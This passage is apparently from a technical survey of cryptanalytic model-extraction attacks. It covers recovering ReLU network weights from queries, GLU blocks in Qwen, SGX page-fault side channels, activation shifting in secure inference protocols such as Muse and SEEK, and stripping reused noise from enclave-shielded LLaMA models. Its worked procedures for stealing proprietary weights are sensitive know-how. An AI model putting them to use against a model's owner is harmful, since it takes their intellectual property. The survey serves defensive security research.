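From the second layer on, the attacker can no longer change one of the layer's inputs at a time. Instead, the attacker makes small random changes to the network's input, computes how each change affects the recovered layers, and solves linear equations for the weights. About half the neurons in the previous layer are off at any point, so the weights on their outputs have no effect there. One critical point might therefore give the weights (a, b, ?, d, ?) and another (a, b, ?, ?, e). The attacker merges them if the ratio of a to b is the same in both.

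Recovering the neurons' signs took the most computation. To do it one neuron at a time, the attacker must control the layer's inputs well enough to change one neuron while keeping the others fixed. This is possible only if the network narrows quickly, by roughly half at each layer. Otherwise, the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs, up to 2ⁿ for n neurons. It can test these guesses against critical points it has already found, so the number of queries stays manageable, but the computing time grows exponentially.

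### What the 2020 attack recovered

In this table, "784-128-1" means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The error is an upper limit on how much the copy's output can differ from the original's within the tested range of inputs.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
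| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The paper lists 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layer widths give 620. Extracting the 784-128-1 network, which recognizes handwritten digits, took less than an hour. Jagielski and colleagues' earlier attack on a network of that size used 1.2 million queries and left an error of about 34, so the copy was useless on at least some inputs. No network had more than three hidden layers, or more than 20 neurons in any hidden layer after the first.

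### Why the outputs must be precise

The attack assumes that the target calculates with 64-bit numbers and returns its output unrounded. It estimates each slope by dividing the difference between two nearly equal outputs by a small step, which magnifies any rounding error. In the example above, a step of 0.001 in x₁ changes the output by at most 0.007. In 16-bit floating point, neighboring numbers near 12 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding could erase the change. A larger step helps, unless it crosses another neuron's critical point.

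Even with 64-bit numbers, Carlini and colleagues found that errors of about one part in a million in the first layer grew to one part in 10,000 in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They therefore added a refinement step in which the attacker uses the rough copy to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, searches nearby for the true ones, and solves for the weights again. This typically cut the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The researchers tested no defenses but expected noise or label-only answers to easily break this version of the attack. Other researchers have since built versions that need only labels.

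### Finding the signs without trying every combination

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced the exponential search with three methods whose running time grows polynomially with the network's size.

The simplest method finds all the signs in a layer at once. The attacker makes n small changes to an input x, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. For each change, the attacker calculates how much each neuron's value moves, except for its sign, and observes how much the output moves. This gives a system of linear equations in which the unknowns are each neuron's effect on the output. A neuron that is off at x has no effect, so its unknown comes out as zero. The attacker then picks the sign that makes the neuron's true value at x negative. A layer of 256 neurons took 257 queries and about 16 seconds.

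These equations have a unique solution only if the attacker can move the layer's inputs in enough independent directions, and ReLUs that are off reduce the number of directions available. The researchers measured this number in an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. For a typical input, 127 independent directions were left after the first hidden layer and 80 after the second, and the number levelled off at about 68.

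For most layers, the attack therefore uses a technique called a neuron wiggle. Starting at a critical point of one neuron, the attacker shifts the input in the direction that changes that neuron most relative to the others, then in the opposite direction, and compares how much the output changes. The output usually changes less on the neuron's off side, where the ReLU blocks its contribution. Other neurons also affect the output and can make the comparison misleading, so the attacker repeats it at 200 critical points and takes the majority result. The comparisons take 600 queries per neuron, in addition to those needed to find the critical points.

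The attacker uses a different method for the last hidden layer. The weights between it and the output are the same for every input, so the attacker can measure them from the changes in slope and then solve for all the signs together. This took 266 queries and about three minutes.

Trying every combination of signs would have taken up to 2²⁵⁶ guesses per layer. The researchers estimated that the new methods would need about half an hour for all eight layers on a 256-core computer. Used alone on every layer, the wiggle method got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, and all 10 had low confidence scores that flagged them for rechecking.

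The researchers tested only the sign recovery on the 1.2-million-parameter classifier, assuming that the attacker already had every neuron's signature. They therefore did not extract the complete classifier, although later papers sometimes imply that they did.

### Getting past the third layer

Recovering those signatures was the harder problem. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier attempt by Foerster and colleagues ran for more than 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each without recovering the fourth layer. The paper traces such failures to two mistakes in the 2020 method.

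One problem is that the equations can have too many solutions. If only two neurons are on in the first layer near a critical point but three are on in the second, the attacker can vary those three values in only two independent ways, which is not enough to find three weights in the next layer. In a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique answer. Liu and colleagues keep all the possible answers from each critical point and look for one shared by two points. This made at least 90% of the points usable.

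The other mistake was to assume that critical points from deeper layers never give matching signatures. They can match if the same neurons are on in all the layers between, and the attack then adds a neuron that does not exist. Liu and colleagues therefore predict where a crease should run if it belongs to the target layer. If the real crease has a bend that the layers recovered so far would not produce, it comes from a deeper layer. Further filters remove suspicious groups that this test misses.

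With these changes and a combination of two of the 2023 sign methods, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each from queries alone. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. Elsewhere, the output can depend on weights the attack did not recover, for instance because their neurons are rarely active.

This is an advance in depth, but the networks are tiny. On the 256-neuron-wide classifier from 2023, Liu and colleagues again tested only the signs, assuming all earlier layers were known. They got every sign right, while using the wiggle alone gave 15 wrong signs with a limited number of critical points.

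Defenders have tried to interfere with signature matching by using a training method called TraintoDefend, which changes how similar a network's weights are to each other. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that gets around this defense by changing how the attacker groups critical points into neurons.

### Why a short shielded segment is easier

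Much of this difficulty comes from having to reach deep layers through shallow ones. An attacker who can write any vector into the input of a shielded segment can bypass the layers before it.

If the segment is one layer with a ReLU, y = ReLU(Wx + b), the attacker can recover it without looking for critical points. Whenever output i is positive, it equals w_i·x + b_i exactly, so the attacker collects d + 1 suitable pairs in which that output is positive and solves for the row as in a linear layer. This requires only known-input access.

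A segment with two layers of weights, y = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, requires searching for critical points, but only in the simplest form. All the critical points belong to the same hidden layer, so the attacker does not have to sort them by layer. No earlier ReLU blocks any of the inputs, so a single critical point gives the neuron's whole signature, and no errors carry forward from earlier layers. The segment also returns a vector, and the change in slope of each entry gives the neuron's outgoing weight to that entry, up to the same unknown scale.

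The attacker does not need to determine the signs. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, a copy with the wrong sign for a neuron still has that neuron's crease in the right place and differs from the original only by a linear function. In the earlier example, using 6·ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) in place of 6·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) makes the output too low by 6x₁ − 12x₂ + 6 everywhere. The attacker can fit this correction with d + 1 queries and add it to the copy to make it functionally equivalent to the original. This works for a hidden layer of any width.

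The 784-32-1 and 784-128-1 networks from 2020 have this form, with a single number as output. They are the best guide to how many queries an attacker would need to extract a two-layer ReLU segment, which is about 20,000 per hidden neuron, or 24 to 30 per weight. That is far more than the budget of under 500 queries that Li and colleagues allow an attacker who wants to imitate a shielded segment. Whether extraction is realistic depends on how many calls the enclave accepts and how fast it answers.

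The advantage shrinks if the enclave accepts only activations that the open layers can produce. The attacker then has to reach the segment through those layers, as in peeling. Their weights are known exactly, so they add no errors, but they still limit the directions in which the attacker can vary the segment's input. Some secure inference protocols, by contrast, have a weakness that lets an attacker alter the input to every layer.

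### Smooth activations

Convolutions cause no special difficulty, because they are matrix multiplications with many repeated and zero weights. Batch normalization, which many image classifiers use, becomes a fixed linear step after training. But instead of ReLU, most current language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which have no crease at zero. Carlini and colleagues considered a piecewise-linear activation, such as ReLU, the one assumption essential to their attack.

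*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents another attack, for activation functions that are almost straight outside a narrow curved region. The attack compares the nearly linear zones on either side of that region and measures higher-order derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. The paper reports recovering both weights and biases, and found signatures easier to recover for several of these activations than for ReLU. The attack can also identify an unknown activation function.

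The curvature alone gives away a lot. If a block computes f(x) = Σ vₖσ(wₖ·x), where σ is smooth, its matrix of second derivatives at x is

H(x) = Σ vₖσ″(wₖ·x) wₖwₖᵀ.

Neuron k adds a multiple of the matrix wₖwₖᵀ to H, and only the multiple depends on the input. The attacker can therefore measure H at many inputs and look for matrices of this form that are common to all the measurements. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses this to find the directions of the hidden weights, then keeps those directions fixed while training the rest of a copy.

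### Gated blocks, normalization and attention

In many language models, the feed-forward block (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately) is gated. It computes

y = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit multiplies two sums of the inputs that have different weights, so neither creases nor the formula for H above applies directly.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered bias-free GLU blocks under conditions much like those of a shielded segment. They took single blocks out of open models, sent them vectors of their choice and read the full output vectors. Second derivatives gave them candidates for the directions of the gate weights, the rows of W_g. To find the remaining quantities, they queried the block at both x and −x. For SiLU, σ(z)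 − σ(−z) = z, while σ(z) + σ(−z) stays the same if z changes sign. Half the difference between the two outputs therefore does not depend on the signs of the gate weights, and they used it to fit everything else. Half the sum depends linearly on each sign, which let them solve for the signs last.

In six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, each with 3,072 hidden units and 1,024 inputs, the copies had median errors below 0.001%, though the attack covered only 128 of the 1,024 outputs. It used 28.5 million queries for each of three layers, whereas recovering a linear layer with 1,024 inputs takes 1,025 queries. Shi and Fu estimate that their attacks would take between 27 hours and 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per call.

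Those results come from blocks run in 64-bit precision, which language models rarely use. When one Qwen layer ran in the 16-bit format BF16, the median error rose to 4.6%, even though this test covered only 192 of the 1,024 inputs. Only about 2% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly, and the attack missed some hidden units. The copy might still be useful, but Shi and Fu tested it only on random vectors and did not measure how well the model worked with the copy in place.

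Normalization causes a different problem. Language models normalize a vector by dividing it by its overall size, so changing one entry changes all the others, and a straight line of inputs becomes a curve. If normalization is the first step inside the segment, the attacker can often do the division outside the segment and treat the result as the input, but can then no longer choose the vector's length. That rules out steps such as setting one entry while leaving the rest alone, or sending very small and very large vectors, as Shi and Fu's method does.

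Attention differs even more from a ReLU network. It multiplies activations from different tokens by each other and passes the results through a softmax, so the output has no linear pieces or creases. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed transformers as an open problem, and Shi and Fu still could not work through attention and the other surrounding steps to reach a block inside a complete model. An enclave that holds a whole transformer layer is therefore much better protected against these methods than one that holds only the feed-forward block.

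### Weights from a real SGX enclave

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, attacked a small network with 11 inputs running inside a real SGX enclave. The network used TensorFlow Microlite, a library for running small models. As in the attacks above, they chose the inputs, but they used a side channel, the pattern of the enclave's memory accesses, instead of precise outputs.

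SGX hides the contents of the enclave's memory, but the operating system still manages that memory in 4 KB pages. An attacker who controls the operating system can make a page unavailable and wait for a page fault when the enclave tries to use it. Page faults alone give a coarse record, because repeated uses of the same page do not cause new ones. Spielman and colleagues therefore used SGX-Step, a tool that interrupts the enclave after every instruction. By checking which pages each instruction had touched, they got an exact record of the program's path.

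The path depends on the weights because many activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, call the exponential function. The version in Intel's enclave library runs different code depending on the size of its argument, with boundaries at about 0.347, 1.04 and 88.7. Suppose an attacker sets every input except one to zero, so that a neuron's value is wx + b, and that the activation function computes the exponential of this value. If the path changes at x = 0.1235 and again at x = 0.47, and the value is positive at both, then

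w = (1.04 − 0.347) / (0.47 − 0.1235) = 2 and b = 0.347 − 2 × 0.1235 = 0.1.

This is a critical-point search that looks for changes in the program's path instead of changes in slope. It also gives the weight's sign and scale directly, because the boundaries are fixed numbers in public code.

The researchers recovered all first-layer weights and biases. After an initial calibration, about 20 runs of the network per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places. They recovered weights in deeper layers only partially and under specific conditions. The attack does not use the network's outputs, so rounding or withholding them would not stop it.

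Intel does not promise that SGX will hide memory access patterns and tells developers to write code whose accesses do not depend on secrets. Developers of cryptographic libraries have long tried to do this, but Spielman and colleagues surveyed widely used machine learning libraries and found many activation functions that do not follow the rule. ReLU can leak if the compiled code branches on whether the input is positive.

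## Shifting activations inside secure inference protocols

Extracting a deep ReLU network takes many queries largely because the attacker can reach the inner layers only through the outer ones. Some cryptographic protocols for private inference accidentally remove this obstacle by letting a user alter the activations between layers without the model's owner noticing. These protocols use no secure hardware, but attacks on them show how much an attacker gains from access to the inner layers.

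### How two parties share an activation

In secure inference, a client has private data, such as a medical scan, and a server has a private model. The client should learn only the model's answer, and the server should learn nothing. Hybrid protocols compute the linear layers with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. ReLU is awkward to compute this way, so the client and server jointly compute the non-linear layers on numbers that neither fully knows.

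*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes the steps for each layer. The client encrypts its input x, and the server computes the encrypted result of y = Wx + b. The server then subtracts a random vector r and returns the result, which the client decrypts to get y − r. This is the client's share of the activation, and r is the server's. The shares add up to y, but neither alone reveals it. The two parties then use their shares to jointly compute new shares of z = ReLU(y), with a fresh random vector. The client encrypts its new share and sends it to the server, which adds its own share and begins the next layer.

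This is secure if both parties follow the protocol, an assumption that cryptographers call semi-honest. But a client can add any vector δ to its share. The shares then add up to y + δ, and the server cannot tell, because a random-looking number still looks random after it is shifted. The client can do the same to its share of z, so it can shift both y and z by any amount at every layer without learning either.

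Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues argue in *Muse* (2021) that relying on clients to be honest is unrealistic, because a service may have many clients with different motives.

### Turning the network into a linear system

Muse includes an attack that uses these shifts to cancel the ReLUs. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU is −3, which the ReLU would normally replace with zero. The client adds 100 to its share before the ReLU and subtracts 100 afterwards:

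| Step | Client's share | Server's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer finishes | −43 | 40 | −3 |
| Client adds 100 | 57 | 40 | 97 |
| ReLU finishes, with a new random share | 85 | 12 | 97 |
| Client subtracts 100 | −15 | 12 | −3 |

The −3 has passed through the ReLU unchanged. The client does not need to know that the value was −3, only that adding 100 is enough to make it positive. If the client does this for every neuron, the network becomes a chain of linear layers.

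Such a chain is equivalent to a single matrix, so the client still has to separate the layers. One way is to apply a large negative shift, which makes a ReLU return zero, and then add any number to the client's share of the output. This lets the client feed any vector into any layer. If the model returns logits, the client can recover the last layer's weights and biases, as with any linear layer whose inputs it can choose.

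The client can then work backwards. It feeds a chosen vector into the second-to-last layer, keeps the outputs of a few of that layer's neurons and sets the rest to zero. Because it knows the last layer's weights, it can solve for those outputs from the logits. Each call gives one equation per logit, so a model with ten classes and a million weights would take about 100,000 calls. Chen and Fan give the same rate for Muse, 1/n_c calls per parameter, if n_c is the number of classes.

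Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2020. The black-box attack used about 24 queries per weight on the 784-32-1 network and about 314 on the 10-10-10-1 network. These networks have one output each, so an attacker who can shift activations should need about one query per weight, which accounts for a range like the one reported. The gain is largest for the small, deep networks, where the black-box attack needs the most queries per weight to recover the inner layers.

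The *MUSE* conference slides (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues) add that the attack recovers the weights exactly. The client's shares list every neuron in its true position and at its true scale, which removes the usual ambiguity over both.

Sources disagree about how deep the tested networks were. Srinivasan and colleagues say they tested networks 100 times deeper than the earlier attack had, with 60 times the parameters. Chen and Fan report a maximum depth of 10 layers for Muse and 4 for the earlier attack, which makes Muse's only 2.5 times as deep. Both agree that the number of queries needed does not grow with depth itself, though Chen and Fan warn that numerical errors can build up in very deep networks.

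### Reading hidden values from labels

Muse's attack needs logits. SEEK needs only the winning class, which it uses to test guesses about one hidden value at a time.

The client first looks for a tie, a setting of the inputs and shifts at which two classes share the highest score. Chen and Fan call this a critical point, but it is unrelated to a ReLU switching. To find one, the client takes two settings that give different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them. It can check a tie with two calls, because it can also shift the final scores. Raising the first class's score slightly should make that class win, and raising the second's should make the second win. If anything else has disturbed the scores, one of these checks will almost certainly fail.

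The client then picks a hidden neuron with an unknown value y before the ReLU and lowers y by 1. If y is −3, the ReLU's output stays at zero and the tie remains. If y is 5, the output drops from 5 to 4 and the tie breaks. The client can therefore learn the sign of y by checking whether the tie breaks.

To find the size of a negative value y, the client adds larger and larger shifts to it until the tie breaks. If y is −3, a shift of 2.9 leaves the ReLU's output at zero and the tie in place, while a shift of 3.1 makes the output positive and breaks the tie, so the client learns that y is between −3.1 and −2.9.

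To recover a positive value, the client subtracts some amount before the ReLU and adds the same amount after it. If y is 5 and the shift is 2, the ReLU returns 3, and adding 2 restores the 5. If the shift is 6, the ReLU returns 0, and adding 6 gives 6 instead of 5, which breaks the tie. The largest shift that still cancels is therefore equal to the hidden value. The idea comes from safe-error attacks on security devices, in which an attacker causes a fault and checks whether the result changes.

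Once the client can read hidden values, it can recover each layer's weights with the same chosen-input method. It reads the layer's outputs first with all inputs at zero, then with one input at a time set to a known number.

A convolutional layer applies the same weight at many positions in the image, so the client can arrange the inputs to make many hidden values equal and test them together. A wrong guess then changes the scores more. If max-pooling (keeping only the largest of several neighboring values) comes before the ReLU, the client pushes the neighbors far below zero so that the pooling does not select them.

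The last layer has no ReLU after it, so the client uses ties between pairs of classes instead. This gives the differences between the classes' weights and biases, which is all the client can learn from labels.

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. SEEK needed an average of 45.8 calls per parameter. They report an average error below 0.03%, with detailed results of 0.0044% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. Errors were usually larger in layers near the output, where a change in a hidden value sometimes moves the two tied scores by nearly the same amount, so they stay tied when they should separate. Repeating the test from a different tie reduces the problem.

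The method extracts each layer independently, so errors do not accumulate with depth and several machines can work at once. That may be necessary, because at 45.8 calls per parameter the whole model takes about 536 million calls, or 17 years at one call per second. Chen and Fan tested the method on a model in PyTorch, an ordinary machine learning library, and do not report testing it against a working encrypted service. Such a service would store activations with limited precision, which could make the recovered weights less accurate.

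The method should also work for other piecewise linear activation functions, such as leaky ReLU. Chen and Fan suggest that it could handle swish by shifting values into the function's nearly linear region, but they did not test this.

### Queries per parameter

Chen and Fan compare their attack with earlier ones:

| Attack | Model returns | Goal | Deepest network | Calls per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
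| *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, direct recovery | Labels | Functional equivalence | 1 layer | 20 to 50 |
| Jagielski and colleagues, training a replacement | Labels | Agreement | No limit | Far below 1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues, direct recovery | Logits | Functional equivalence | 2 layers | About 10 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Logits | Functional equivalence | 4 layers | About 200 |
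| Lehmkuhl and colleagues | Logits | Exact weights | 10 layers | 1/n_c |
| Chen and Fan | Labels | Exact weights | No limit | About 50 |

The figure of 200 queries per weight for Carlini and colleagues covers a wide range. On their largest network, which had a single hidden layer, they needed only about 30, fewer than SEEK. SEEK's advantages are that it works at any depth and needs only labels. Training a replacement model takes far fewer queries than either method, but aims only to agree with the original model's outputs.

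The comparison between Muse and SEEK is the most useful for judging how well label-only answers protect a model. Both attackers can shift every activation, and the main difference is that Muse's attacker sees the logits while SEEK's sees only the label. With 1,000 classes, as in the usual version of ResNet-18, Muse's formula gives 0.001 calls per parameter, compared with SEEK's 45.8. Hiding the logits therefore means that extraction takes tens of thousands of times more calls in principle, but does not prevent it.

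### Authenticating the shares

Muse makes the client prove that it has not changed its shares. The server picks a secret number α, and for every value v the parties hold shares of both v and a tag, αv. If α is 7, a client that adds 2 to its share of v must also add 14 to its share of the tag to keep the tag correct, but it does not know α and has to guess. The parties calculate modulo a large prime, and with a 44-bit prime a guess succeeds less than once in eight trillion tries.

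The tags must also be checked at each ReLU. Muse computes each ReLU with a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit that the client can evaluate only with the right key for each input bit. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an extra step that releases these keys only if the client's input matches its tag. A client that shifts its share therefore cannot evaluate the ReLU on the shifted value.

Muse does most of the additional work before the client's input arrives. According to the slides, this preparation takes about 2.2 times as long as in Delphi, the semi-honest protocol on which Muse builds, but requires about 20 times as much communication. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) puts Muse's computation and communication at roughly 15 times Delphi's.

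Later protocols reduced this overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) redesigned the ReLU step, which had caused nearly all of Muse's communication. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) made the garbled circuits smaller and sped up the encrypted matrix multiplications. Tags roughly double the work in linear layers, because the server must multiply both the activation and its tag by the weights. CRISP avoids much of this extra work by storing the activation and the tag as the two parts of one complex number.

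| Protocol | Compared with | Speed | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, after preparation | Semi-honest equivalent | 1.7 to 2.2 times slower | 1.4 times as much |
| SIMC | Muse | Up to 11.4 times faster | 23 to 29 times less |
| SIMC 2.0 | SIMC | 2.3 to 4.3 times faster | At least 1.3 times less in non-linear layers |
| CRISP | SIMC | Up to 43% less delay | Up to 94% less |

Chandran and colleagues report that SIMC outperformed the best semi-honest system of its time, so protecting against dishonest clients need not make a protocol slower than the ones people already use. However, mc2-project describes its published *Muse* code as an academic prototype that is not ready for production. Transformers are harder to protect because their non-linear functions are more complex than ReLU. Shen, Zhang and colleagues note that most secure protocols for transformers still assume semi-honest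 parties.

Tags stop a client from altering activations, but not from reading them if they leak. Fang and colleagues argue that activations could leak if someone combined SIMC with reusable garbled circuits, which process several inputs with the same keys. The client could then learn the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs and find the weights by linear regression. In a test on one layer of a seven-layer image classifier, the mean squared error was below 0.0001, or a typical error of up to 0.01 per weight, which is small only if the weights are much larger. The basic SIMC protocol does not have this weakness.

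Tags also cannot help when the protocol has the client supply an activation. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), the client runs the first layers of a language model itself and enters the result into the protocol. A dishonest client could enter a vector that no text would produce and might learn about the weights from the answer. The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof that the vector comes from real tokens, which the server can check without learning the tokens.

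A protocol can avoid the problem by never giving the client intermediate shares, for example by running the whole network under homomorphic encryption or in one garbled circuit. Shuffling the neurons before each ReLU is much less effective. Chen and Fan estimate that it makes their attack only a constant factor harder.

### When an enclave has the same weakness

An enclave that sends masked activations to an untrusted GPU is in much the same position as the server in these protocols. The GPU receives x + r and should return (x + r)W. If its owner adds δ to the product, the enclave gets xW + δ after removing the mask. The enclave then applies the ReLU, adds a new mask and sends the result back. The GPU's owner can subtract δ before the next multiplication. As in Muse, the mask hides the activation but does not prevent the shift. None of the Muse or SEEK experiments involved an enclave, so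 this comparison is based only on the arithmetic.

The weights can be at risk only if the GPU's owner doesn't already have them. In Slalom, the owner knows the weights, so there is nothing to extract. The shifts could still threaten the user's data, because SEEK's test reveals hidden activations, but Slalom's enclave checks the GPU's products. The model is at risk in designs that also disguise the weights. An owner who can shift activations and see the final answers can then test guesses about the hidden values, and may need to recover only the key to the disguise.

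If the activations cross the boundary unmasked, the attacker may be able to solve for the weights from recorded values without shifting any activations. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which studies models split between a trusted and an untrusted party, proposes a masked protocol to prevent this. It proves the protocol secure against an untrusted party that follows it, but the proof does not cover one that changes the values.

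A design like DarkneTZ, which keeps several consecutive layers inside the enclave, is less exposed to this attack. The device's owner may be able to choose the input to the first hidden layer, but the activations between hidden layers never leave secure memory, so the owner cannot cancel the ReLUs inside or read the layers one by one. Sending every matrix multiplication to the GPU is faster, but gives the owner a chance to interfere at every layer.

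An enclave can close this gap by checking the GPU's results. Soter and TSQP, two designs that Saini and colleagues examine, mix in test inputs whose answers the enclave already knows. *DarKnight* (2022) has the GPU do redundant work so that the enclave can compare results. The enclave must finish checking before the owner sees anything that depends on the altered value. If it uses fresh masks, it can wait until just before it releases the final answer, but without masks it must check each product before it sends out the next activation.

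Any values that the enclave or server prepares in advance must also be correct. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out that a wrong precomputed value can still have a valid tag. The tag shows only that nobody has changed the value since the tag was made.

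## Filtering reused masking noise out of an enclave's answers

Masking an activation with random noise protects it only if the enclave uses each noise vector once. Saini and colleagues studied enclaves that build their noise from a small stored set, which is much faster. They found that the device's owner can filter out this noise and recover the secret ordering that protects the model's weights. They measured speeds on SGX hardware but ran the attacks in simulation.

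### Mask, offload and restore

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed the design behind the main example. The model's owner shuffles the rows of each weight matrix before sending it to the customer's device. A shuffled matrix gives the right result only if the entries of its input are shuffled in the same order. The secret orders stay in the enclave, so the weights alone are of little use.

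The GPU does nearly all the work, and the enclave steps in once per layer, just before the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Call this matrix W and the activation that enters it a. In the Llama version that Saini and colleagues describe, the GPU computes a in its true order but holds W only in the shuffled form ρᵀW, where ρ is a secret permutation. The exchange then has three steps:

1. The enclave adds a noise vector m to a, shuffles the sum and sends the GPU (a + m)ρ.
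2. The GPU multiplies this by ρᵀW. The two shuffles cancel, which leaves aW + mW.
3. The enclave subtracts mW, the effect of the noise. It then adds h, the running total that each layer updates, and shuffles the result into the order that the next layer expects.

Without the noise, an attacker could compare a with aρ and work out the shuffle. Saini and colleagues find the same pattern of masking, offloading and restoring in other designs, including ShadowNet and SLIP.

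### Why fresh noise is slow

The enclave needs mW to subtract it. Multiplying a new m by W takes as much work as multiplying a by W, which is the computation the enclave was meant to offload. In LLaMA-3 8B, W has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns and takes up 112 MB at 16 bits per weight, or 224 MB as the 32-bit integers that the masking requires.

A tempting shortcut is to prepare K noise vectors n₁, …, n_K at startup and store them with their effects, n₁W, …, n_KW. For each activation, the enclave draws random coefficients α₁, …, α_K and computes

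m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K and mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW).

This gives a different m each time without another multiplication by W. Saini and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-3 8B:

| | Fresh noise | Stored noise |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Computing time per layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, eight requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

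The first two figures for stored noise assume K = 10. A larger K uses more memory and time, and an enclave with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 noise vectors per layer.

The researchers ran their enclave code on a single processor thread, so a faster implementation would probably narrow the gap. On their test server, which had 4 GB of protected memory, speed is a bigger obstacle than space.

### Finding the noise and removing it

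The noise m is always a linear combination of the same K vectors, whatever coefficients the enclave picks. With K = 10, the noise in LLaMA-3 8B lies in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. Shuffling the entries changes the subspace but not its dimension.

The attacker controls everything outside the enclave and can send it any vector in place of a. The first vector to send is all zeros, because the enclave then returns mρ, which is pure shuffled noise. K such answers almost always span the whole noise subspace. The attacker finds K perpendicular unit vectors that span it, makes them the columns of a matrix Q, and computes the filter

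C = I − QQᵀ.

Multiplying any noise vector by C gives zero. (The enclave works with integers modulo a prime, where perpendicular unit vectors may not exist, but Gaussian elimination can produce a filter with the same effect.)

The attacker then sends a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The enclave moves the 1 to some position k and adds noise. The filter removes the noise and turns the 1 into the k-th column of C. The attacker looks up which column it is and learns that the shuffle moves entry j to position k.

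For a small example, take d = 4 and K = 1. The stored noise vector is (1, 2, 1, 2), and the shuffle moves entries 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The attacker knows neither. When the attacker sends the zero vector, the enclave happens to draw the coefficient 3, masks with (3, 6, 3, 6) and returns the shuffled version, (6, 6, 3, 3). All the noise must therefore be a multiple of u = (2, 2, 1, 1). Since u·u = 10, the filter is C = I − uuᵀ/10:

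```
C = |  0.6  −0.4  −0.2  −0.2 |
    | −0.4   0.6  −0.2  −0.2 |
    | −0.2  −0.2   0.9  −0.1 |
    | −0.2  −0.2  −0.1   0.9 |
```

Four more calls reveal the shuffle:

| Input | Secret coefficient | Enclave's answer | After filtering | Column of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | (10, 10, 6, 5) | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.9, −0.1) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | −2 | (−3, −4, −2, −2) | (0.6, −0.4, −0.2, −0.2) | 1 |
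| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | (2, 2, 1, 2) | (−0.2, −0.2, −0.1, 0.9) | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | (8, 9, 4, 4) | (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2, −0.2) | 2 |

Knowing ρ, the attacker can put the rows of W back in order. Applying the same procedure to the enclave's restoring step gives the order that the next layer expects, which lets the attacker recover that layer's other matrices. The attacker can repeat this through the whole model.

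Shuffling does not change the weights, so the copy is exact. In the researchers' test, the rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on the math benchmark GSM8K, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

Other attacks compare the disguised weights themselves with a public base model. Zhou and colleagues do this with Collapse (September 2026). *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) does it by projecting out a mask that the defender reused across a matrix's columns.

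### How many calls the attack needs

For one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, the attacker sends 10 zero vectors and 14,336 unit vectors, or 14,346 calls in all. Each call uses the activation of one token, so 113 prompts of 128 tokens would provide enough. Saini and colleagues estimate the time to recover one layer's ρ in four models with K = 10:

| Model | Length of a | Calls | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
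| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

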